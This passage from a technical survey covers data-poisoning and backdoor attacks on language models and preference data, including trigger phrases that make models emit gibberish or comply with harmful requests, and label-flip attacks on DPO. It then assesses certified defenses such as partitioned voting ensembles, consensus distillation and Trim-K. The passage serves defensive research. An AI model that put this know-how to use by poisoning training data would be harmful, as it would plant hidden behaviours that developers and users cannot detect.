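Attackers may need a roughly constant number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens, and inserted documents in which a trigger phrase came before random gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. The attack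 failed with 100 documents.

They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests. They mixed in examples in which the model complied whenever a trigger was present, and the attack's success depended mainly on the number of these examples and little on the amount of clean data.

If this also holds for preference data, an undivided model remains vulnerable to the same 250 poisoned items however much clean data the developer adds. Partitioning protects better as the dataset grows, because the developer can keep the shard size fixed and add shards, which lets the vote withstand more poisoned items. If each shard has 500 comparisons and the members vote unanimously, withstanding 250 changes takes 501 shards, or about 250,000 comparisons. If the members are right 72% of the time, the average radius reaches 250 at about 570,000 comparisons.

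This advantage disappears if the number of poisoned comparisons grows with the dataset. If one annotator in 200 is malicious, hiring ten times as many annotators brings in ten times as many poisoned comparisons, and the limit of $1/(2n)$ again decides the outcome.

Souly and colleagues studied pretraining and supervised fine-tuning data, and there seems to be no comparable test on preference data. Experiments that raise the poisoned share of a single dataset, as PoisonBench did, can't separate the effect of the share from the effect of the number of poisoned comparisons, because both rise together. A direct test would be to insert the same 250 poisoned comparisons into datasets of 10,000, 40,000 and 160,000 and train a reward model or DPO policy on each.

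The number of poisoned examples each member sees also helps explain why voting can work beyond what its certificate guarantees. Wang and Feizi describe "poisoning overfitting", in which an attack becomes less successful when the training set shrinks and the poisoned percentage stays the same. A model that sees only a few poisoned examples may memorize them without learning the general rule that the trigger is supposed to teach. Random assignment to shards likewise gives each member less data with about the same poisoned percentage. This may partly explain why the planted names in the PoisonBench test mostly vanished from the 20-member ensemble, even though about 10% of the data in every shard was poisoned.

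Wang and Feizi tested it by adding a black square to some of their training images and relabeling them all as one class. With 32 poisoned images among 1.28 million, a large square fooled the single model on 70% of test images and a 16-member ensemble on 23%. With 384 poisoned images, the figures were 98% and 97%, so voting gave almost no protection. A single-pixel mark was much harder to learn, and with 3,843 poisoned images it fooled the single model on 81% of test images and the ensemble on 2%.

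These results don't fit the idea that every model needs the same number of poisoned images regardless of its clean data. If that were so, an attack on 16 members would need up to 16 times as many as an attack on one. With the large square, the single model reached a 95% failure rate at 128 poisoned images, and the ensemble needed at most 384, or three times as many, to pass that rate. At 384, each member had seen about 24, so members with little clean data learned the trigger from fewer examples. The members' networks were also narrower than the single model's, which may have contributed. Either way, a developer can't safely estimate the strength of the defense by multiplying Souly and colleagues' 250 by the number of shards.

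### Certificates for empty answers

A certificate measures agreement, and ensemble members can agree because they have learned very little. Suppose a developer sets the learning rate to zero. All 500 members stay identical to the starting model, so every vote is 500–0 and the radius is at its maximum of 250. The certificate is correct, but only because no comparisons, poisoned or honest, can affect this ensemble.

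An ensemble that refuses every request would have excellent certificates against harmful answers but would be useless. Small shards push real ensembles in this direction, as when the DPO policies in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* drifted into the same stock sentences and refusals. A developer therefore needs to publish several other figures alongside the certified radius.

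Certified accuracy is the share of test cases in which the output is both right and certified at a given budget. Levine and Feizi reported it for images. Publishing accuracy and radius separately can leave this share unclear. In the tool-calling experiment, the ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, and in half the cases the vote was near-unanimous, so an attacker would have needed at least 249 poisoned examples to change it. All the wrong choices could be among the near-unanimous ones, so these figures guarantee only that about 17% of the cases were both right and near-unanimous. The true share is probably much higher, but it can't be calculated from the published medians.

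An evaluation also needs scores for the untuned starting model, to show whether the members learned anything, and for a single model trained on all the data, to show how much splitting lowered performance. Ghitu and Wicker reported that the starting model scored 40% on the tool task, so their 500 members had clearly learned from 100 examples each. They gave no score for a single model trained on all 50,000 examples.

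For open-ended answers, a developer should also measure how often the ensemble refuses harmless requests, how varied its answers are, and how often a judge prefers them to the single model's, as Barla and colleagues did for policies trained on two or three shards. The developer should report the sampling temperature with these results, because a lower temperature makes members agree more often. Ghitu and Wicker used 0.25 for their stability results and 0.15 for validity, so the temperature may explain part of the gap between the two.

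### Compute, storage and waiting time

Training many small members needn't take more compute than training one model, because each comparison is used to train only one member. Ghitu and Wicker report that their ensemble of 500 tool-calling members took under two hours to train and deploy on one GPU.

Wang and Feizi further reduced the computation needed to train image ensembles. A member that learns from a sixteenth of the data may not need a full-size network, so they divided the width of each layer by $\sqrt{k}$. Computation in most layers grows with the square of the width, so $k$ narrow members need roughly as much as one full-width model. Sixteen of them took 2.9 hours to train in total, compared with 5.3 hours for the single model. They were still slower at test time, taking 78 seconds for 50,000 images compared with 14, because computation in some parts of the network doesn't shrink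 as fast.

Developers can't do the same to a pretrained language model, whose width is already fixed. They could start from a smaller pretrained model, but it would contain less knowledge. Developers usually save space by training adapters. A LoRA adapter of rank $r$ stores $2dr$ numbers for a $d \times d$ weight matrix, instead of $d^2$. With $d = 2{,}048$ and $r = 8$, that is 0.8% of the matrix, so 500 adapters take up about four times the space of the matrices they modify. Full fine-tuning takes much more storage. Kaufmann and colleagues updated all 8 billion parameters of their reward model. At two bytes per parameter, 321 such members would occupy about 5 terabytes. Adapters would need far less, but a developer would first have to check that they are as accurate as full fine-tuning on small shards.

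Splitting adds the most computation when the ensemble answers a user. On one L40 graphics processor, Ghitu and Wicker's untuned tool-calling model answered in 0.3 seconds, while 500 members running one after another took 150 seconds. Spreading the members over many processors could reduce the wait to 0.3 seconds, but each answer would still take 500 times as much computation as one model's.

Tuning only the last layers avoids much of this computation. Ghitu and Wicker froze the first 13 layers of their 16-layer model, so one pass through those layers could serve all members. An ensemble of 500 then computes 1,513 layers (13 shared and $500 \times 3$ separate) instead of 8,000, or about a fifth as many. The measured speedup was up to 5.9 times, which would cut 150 seconds to about 25. The frozen layers aren't trained on the examples, so sharing them doesn't let poison pass between members,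 and the certificate stays valid. But tuning so few layers lowered the ensemble's accuracy by 13 points and its median radius by about a third.

Reward-model ensembles avoid most of this delay because they score responses while the policy trains, and users later talk only to the policy. Scoring a finished response also takes one pass through each reward model, whereas generating a response with an ensemble of policies takes a pass through every policy for each token. The guarantee is weaker, though, because the certificate covers the reward models' votes on pairs of responses and not the policy that results from them.

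### Returning to a single model

A developer can also use a slow ensemble once, to write training data for a single model. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) tested this form of distillation in *Defense via Consensus*. They assume that the data comes from several suppliers, some of whom may be malicious, and train one teacher model on each supplier's data. The teachers then jointly write a new response to every prompt in the datasets, choosing each token by a consensus rule. Finally, a fresh copy of the starting model, the student, trains on the new responses.

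Their simplest rule, which PEPO also uses, takes the lowest probability that any teacher gives each token, so one poisoned teacher can suppress a token. Their other main rule depends on how each teacher has changed from the starting model. If all the teachers have raised a token's probability, the rule applies the smallest rise. If all have lowered it, the rule applies the smallest drop. If they disagree on the direction, the rule keeps the starting model's probability.

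This limits what poisoned teachers can do even when only one teacher is clean, because before rescaling, every token's probability lies between the starting model's and the clean teacher's. Suppose the starting model complies with a harmful request 20% of the time, a clean teacher 0.1% of the time and a poisoned teacher 99.9% of the time. Because the teachers moved in opposite directions from the starting model, the combined model still complies 20% of the time. The poisoned teacher has undone the clean one's safety training but hasn't made the combined model worse than the starting model. That could still be a large loss in preference tuning, where the comparisons are often meant to teach the model to refuse harmful requests.

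In Narang and colleagues' simplest experiment, two teachers learned to end every answer with a joke, and each learned to open with its own planted word. The teachers' joint answers ended with a joke in 305 of 320 cases and the student's in 301, and neither opened with a planted word. In a harder test, all four teachers learned to classify users' requests, and one, two or three also trained on bad medical advice. The students classified 86–88% of requests correctly, about as well as the teachers, and gave bad medical advice in 2.5–5% of answers, even when three of the four teachers had learned it. Averaging the teachers' adapters into one model also kept the classification skill but kept more of the bad advice.

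If every teacher must agree, the model loses any skill that one supplier failed to teach. Narang and colleagues therefore tried a quorum, which gives each token the highest probability that at least $q$ teachers meet or exceed. When one of four suppliers left out the jokes, a quorum of three restored them. In the medical test, the same quorum gave bad advice in 1, 13 and 36 of 80 answers as the number of bad teachers rose from one to three. The quorum must exceed the number of suppliers an attacker controls, so one attacker can defeat it by posing as several suppliers.

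Unlike the members of a partitioned ensemble, each of these teachers trained on one supplier's whole dataset. A malicious supplier could have corrupted all of it, much as a malicious annotator could corrupt a shard assigned by account. Narang and colleagues measured rates of behavior and don't claim a certificate. They used supervised fine-tuning, left reinforcement learning and reward models to future work, and didn't test suppliers who adapt to the consensus rule.

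A certificate on the ensemble's answers doesn't generally carry over to a student model trained on those answers. As with best-of-n selection, the proof fails if an attack can change even one of the student's training examples. An ensemble can also rarely certify a long answer in full. With 20 DPO policies and an attack budget of five, a plain vote certified only the first one or two tokens of an average answer.

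Labels are a better target for distillation than whole answers because a collective certificate can bound how many labels one attack can change. In Chen and colleagues' bank experiment, one corrupted shard could change at most 282 of 10,000 labels. A single poisoned record could therefore produce up to 282 poisoned labels, all used to train the same student. The effect on the student depends on how far a few changed labels can move a model that trains on all the data at once.

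## Guarantees from robust training on the undivided data

For models much simpler than a large neural network, researchers can prove limits on how far a few changed labels can move the result. Several methods use these limits to protect a single model trained on all the comparisons, avoiding the accuracy lost by training on small shards.

### Discarding improbable comparisons

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, assume an attacker who sees all $N$ comparisons and rewrites up to $\varepsilon N$ of them, responses as well as labels. Their method fits a reward model by trimmed maximum likelihood, which chooses the reward parameters and the comparisons to keep at the same time:

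$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \; \max_{|S| = (1-\varepsilon)N} \; \sum_{n \in S} \log P_\theta(o_n \mid x_n)$$

Here $x_n$ is the difference between the two responses' features and $o_n$ is the recorded choice. Solving this exactly is hard in general, so the algorithm alternates between keeping the $(1-\varepsilon)N$ comparisons that the current reward makes most probable and refitting the reward to them, until the fit barely improves. A poisoned comparison is kept only if the fitted reward makes it about as probable as the honest ones, which limits how much it can shift the reward. On its own, the alternation works only against changed labels. To handle rewritten responses, the algorithm first rescales the features with a robust estimate of their covariance and filters out outliers.

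The policy also has to learn from the corrupted data, so the method trains it with a reinforcement learning algorithm designed for corrupted data. When the data cover the possible responses unevenly, the method also uses a set of plausible reward models and optimizes the policy for its worst-case reward across that set, as Pessimistic Median of MLEs does.

The guarantee bounds the gap in average reward between the learned policy and a target policy, such as the best one. The proofs assume an $H$-step task whose rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features.

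| Assumption about the data | Bound on the gap, without constants | Factor in $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon = 0.2\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons cover every feature direction | $H^3\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon^{1-o(1)}$ | 0.024 |
| Low relative condition number | $H^2 d\sqrt{\varepsilon} + H^{5/4}d^{3/4}\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 0.045 and 0.21 |
| Bounded generalized coverage ratio | $H^2 d^{3/2}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ | 0.045 |

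The guarantees in the lower two rows rely on a much weaker assumption about the data, roughly that it covers what the target policy does. The $o(1)$ in the top row matters in practice because the actual factor is $\varepsilon\exp(\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)})$, which is 12 times $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is 0.2%.

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) start from a similar idea in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*. They treat wrong labels as rare outliers and add a penalty to the likelihood that keeps the number of suspected outliers small. They are concerned with annotators who make mistakes, not with attackers.

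### Discarding influential comparisons

Trimming by probability requires guessing which comparisons are false. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) avoid this guess in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. Their earlier attack relied on a property of log-linear DPO, where flipping a label shifts the gradient by a fixed vector. The length of that vector, $s_i = \beta\|\psi(x,y^+) - \psi(x,y^-)\|$, is the same whichever response the label favors, so a developer can calculate it from poisoned data. Trim-K DPO removes the $K$ comparisons with the largest $s_i$ and trains on the rest. The attacker may flip any $K$ labels, and the developer must know $K$ or an upper bound on it.

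Soft-Trim-K keeps all the comparisons but weights the one ranked $j$-th among the top $K$ by $e^{-(K+1-j)/\tau}$. The method approaches Trim-K as $\tau$ shrinks and ordinary DPO as $\tau$ grows.

The theorem compares training on the attacked data with ordinary DPO on the full clean data. At any parameters in the training region, the two gradients differ by at most

$$\bar\Delta = \frac{K s_{(K+1)} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}}{N} + \frac{K s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}$$

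where $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest score. The left-hand term is the cost of discarding honest comparisons, and the right-hand term is the effect of flips that survive. If both runs use full-batch gradient descent from the same starting point, their parameters never end up further apart than $\bar\Delta/\mu$, where $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves. For every prompt, the KL divergence between the two policies is then at most $\tfrac12(\bar\Delta/\mu)^2$.

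The value of $\mu$ depends on the region that training stays inside, which the theorem assumes rather than derives. Adding a quadratic penalty on distance from the reference parameters increases $\mu$ but also pulls the policy away from the clean DPO policy.

This formula does not show that trimming helps. In ordinary DPO, $K$ flips shift the average gradient by at most $\sum_{j\le K} s_{(j)}/N$. $\bar\Delta$ already includes this term, so it is never smaller than the limit for ordinary DPO. Trim-K can have the better guarantee only if discarding the comparisons changes the average gradient much less than the formula allows. Yang and colleagues also say that the theorem doesn't rank the methods.

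Yang and colleagues trained log-linear policies on 160,000 comparisons from a Reddit-based dataset, using 384 features from a frozen text encoder, and flipped 30% of the labels. They measured the KL divergence from the clean DPO policy on held-out prompts. When the attacker flipped the labels with the highest scores, the divergence was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 for Trim-K. This attack is the best case for Trim-K, which discards the same comparisons that the attacker flipped. Against the targeted attack from their earlier work, with the quadratic penalty added to every method, the divergences were much closer: 0.130 for DPO, 0.123 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.118 for Trim-K. With smaller poison budgets, the defense could do more harm than the attack.

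### Targets that an attacker can't reach

A developer may care less about the total shift than about whether an attacker could produce one particular bad policy. Yang and colleagues answer this for log-linear DPO with a quadratic penalty. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the clean loss, summed over all comparisons, at the parameters of the attacker's target policy. Training can end exactly at the target only if the flips cancel $g^\dagger$. Let $V$ be the matrix whose columns are the shifts $v_i$ from each possible flip, let $B$ be the length of the longest one, and let $\mu(V)$, the coherence, be the largest absolute cosine between any two. No attack with $K$ flips can reduce the gradient at the target to length $e$ or less if either of these conditions holds:

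$$\|g^\dagger\| - e > \sqrt{K}\,\|V\|_2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad (\|g^\dagger\| - e)^2 > B^2\big(K + \mu(V)K(K-1)\big)$$

The condition on the right accounts for the directions of the flips, which add up fully only if they push the same way. With $\beta = 1$, the longest possible shift per flip is 2, so twenty flips in the same direction can cancel a gradient of length 40. If they are all perpendicular, they can cancel at most 8.9, and if no two have a cosine above 0.2, at most 19.6. But one pair of near-identical comparisons anywhere in the dataset raises the coherence to about 1 and the limit back to 40.

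These certificates contain no hidden constants, but each covers a single target, and an attacker could choose another. With $e = 0$, a certificate rules out only reaching the target exactly, so the attacker might still get close. Computing $g^\dagger$ also requires clean labels. The certificates therefore suit a developer who trusts a dataset today and worries that someone will tamper with it later.

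### An attacker who watches the training

When a developer continually updates a model from user feedback, an attacker can see how the model responds and adjust. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, assume the attacker has full knowledge of the training so far. With probability $\varepsilon$, the attacker chooses the next training example from an allowed set, and otherwise the example is honest. The attacker wants to maximize the long-run average of some loss $\ell(\theta)$.

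The certificate uses an arbitrary function $\lambda(\theta)$ of the model's parameters. Whatever the attacker does, the long-run average loss is at most

$$\sup_{\theta,\, z}\; \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda(\theta')\big] + \ell(\theta) - \lambda(\theta) \Big)$$

where $z$ is the attacker's example and $\theta'$ the parameters after the next update. The changes in $\lambda$ from one step to the next add up to the difference between its last and first values. Divided by the number of steps, that difference vanishes, provided that $\lambda$ stays bounded, so including the changes doesn't affect the average loss. No step can exceed the worst case over all parameters and all allowed examples, so the average can't either.

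The inequality holds for any update rule, but the bound is useful only if one can compute the worst case and find a $\lambda$ that makes it small. Bose and colleagues do this with quadratic functions for mean estimation and linear classification. They also use the certificate to choose the learning rate and regularization strength. In tests on images with 1–5% poisoning, the loss under three kinds of attack always stayed below the certified bound.

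Bose and colleagues applied the method to reward learning with HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that people scored for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. A pretrained BERT model turned each prompt and response into features, which they reduced to 30 dimensions, and the reward was a linear function of these. Some choices of learning rate and regularization left the reward model vulnerable, both by the certificate and under actual attacks, while others had much lower certified losses. The experiment used scores for single responses rather than comparisons. Extending it to comparisons looks straightforward, because a linear reward model that learns from comparisons is a linear classifier of feature differences, but they didn't test this.

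Every method here has a further problem when feedback comes from a live product, because users compare responses that the current policy wrote. An attack that changes the policy therefore also changes the honest comparisons that come later. For a partitioned ensemble, this could alter every shard. The certificate from Bose and colleagues doesn't cover this case either, because it assumes that honest examples always come from the same distribution.

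### How these guarantees differ from a vote certificate

| Method | What the attacker can do | What the guarantee bounds | Where the proof holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partitioned vote | Change any comparisons in a limited number of shards | Whether one output changes | Any deterministic training procedure |
| Mandal and colleagues | Rewrite a fraction $\varepsilon$ of comparisons | Average reward lost | Linear rewards and transitions |
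| Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K | Flip $K$ labels | Distance from the clean DPO policy | Log-linear policies in a bounded region |
| Yang and colleagues | Flip $K$ labels | Whether training can end at a given target | Log-linear DPO with a quadratic penalty |
| Bose and colleagues | Choose each new example with probability $\varepsilon$ | Long-run average loss | Linear models |

A bound on average performance does not rule out a backdoor. If a trigger appears in one prompt in a million, misbehaving every time it appears lowers a policy's average reward by at most a millionth of the largest possible drop. A vote certificate can protect the response to a triggered prompt if the clean members agree on it. But the certificate can also protect a wrong answer, whereas the bound from Mandal and colleagues limits how much worse the policy can be than a good one. The Trim-K bound lies between these two guarantees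 because it holds for every prompt but only limits changes in probability.

A vote certificate also covers language models of any size. The other guarantees would apply to a reward model that is a linear function of a frozen language model's features, as in the BERT experiment, but not to one trained by ordinary tuning, which changes the features too. Yang and colleagues also tested their methods on small nonlinear policies but have no theorem for that case.

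A single robustly trained model can learn from nearly all the comparisons. Its bound worsens gradually as the poison budget grows, whereas a vote certificate stops working once the attacker reaches half the members. A developer can also combine the two approaches by trimming within each shard.

### Twenty flipped labels in 10,000 comparisons

Suppose an attacker flips 20 labels in a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, so $\varepsilon = 0.2\%$.

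With partitioning and a hash that ignores which response won, a unanimous vote of 41 members, each trained on about 244 comparisons, withstands all 20 flips. So does a 70–30 vote of 100 members if the tie-break favors the winner. The developer could verify by counting votes that no 20 flips would have changed the ensemble's choice on this pair, but can't predict how many pairs will get such a vote. At 580 comparisons per shard, the smallest size that Kaufmann and colleagues tested, the dataset fills only 17 shards, which can withstand at most 8 flips.

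The examples for the other methods use a model with the 384 features from the Trim-K experiments. With the method from Mandal and colleagues, the developer could claim that the policy's average reward is within some distance of the best policy's. If a whole response counts as one step, the bound in the bottom row of their table is about $336\,C\nu\kappa$. $C$ is an unspecified constant in the theorem, $\nu$ describes the data's coverage, and $\kappa$ is at least 4 and grows as preferences become more one-sided. Under the theorem's assumptions about the size of rewards, the average rewards of any two policies differ by at most about 39. The bound is therefore informative only if $C\nu$ is below about 0.03, and nobody has published a value for $C$.

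For log-linear DPO with $\beta = 1$, the 20 flips can shift the average gradient by at most 0.004, and $\bar\Delta$ for Trim-K is at most 0.012. After $T$ full-batch steps of size $\eta$, the distance between the parameters and those of the clean run is at most $\eta T$ times the corresponding bound, and the probability of any response differs by at most half that distance. After 10 steps of size 1, the developer could claim that no response's probability has moved by more than 2 percentage points with ordinary DPO, or 6 with Trim-K. This claim involves no unknown constants.

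For training that runs to convergence, the bound depends on $\mu$, which can't exceed about 0.0026 if training uses all 384 directions. The Trim-K formula then gives a distance of at least 4.6, which allows any change in probability. Even with no penalty from trimming, the bound would allow a shift of 77 percentage points.

In the same setting, the target certificates would let the developer claim that 20 flips can't make training end at any policy where the summed clean gradient is longer than 40. If all the shifts are equally long, the condition that uses $\|V\|_2$ doesn't improve on this, because with 10,000 comparisons and 384 features it helps only above 26 flips.

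The developer could use the certificate from Bose and colleagues to compute an upper bound on the long-run average loss of a linear reward model when each new example is poisoned with probability 0.2%. The bound is a number with no unspecified constants, but computing it requires a clean sample of the honest data. It also applies to training that continues indefinitely, and 10,000 updates may be too few for the loss to reach its long-run average.
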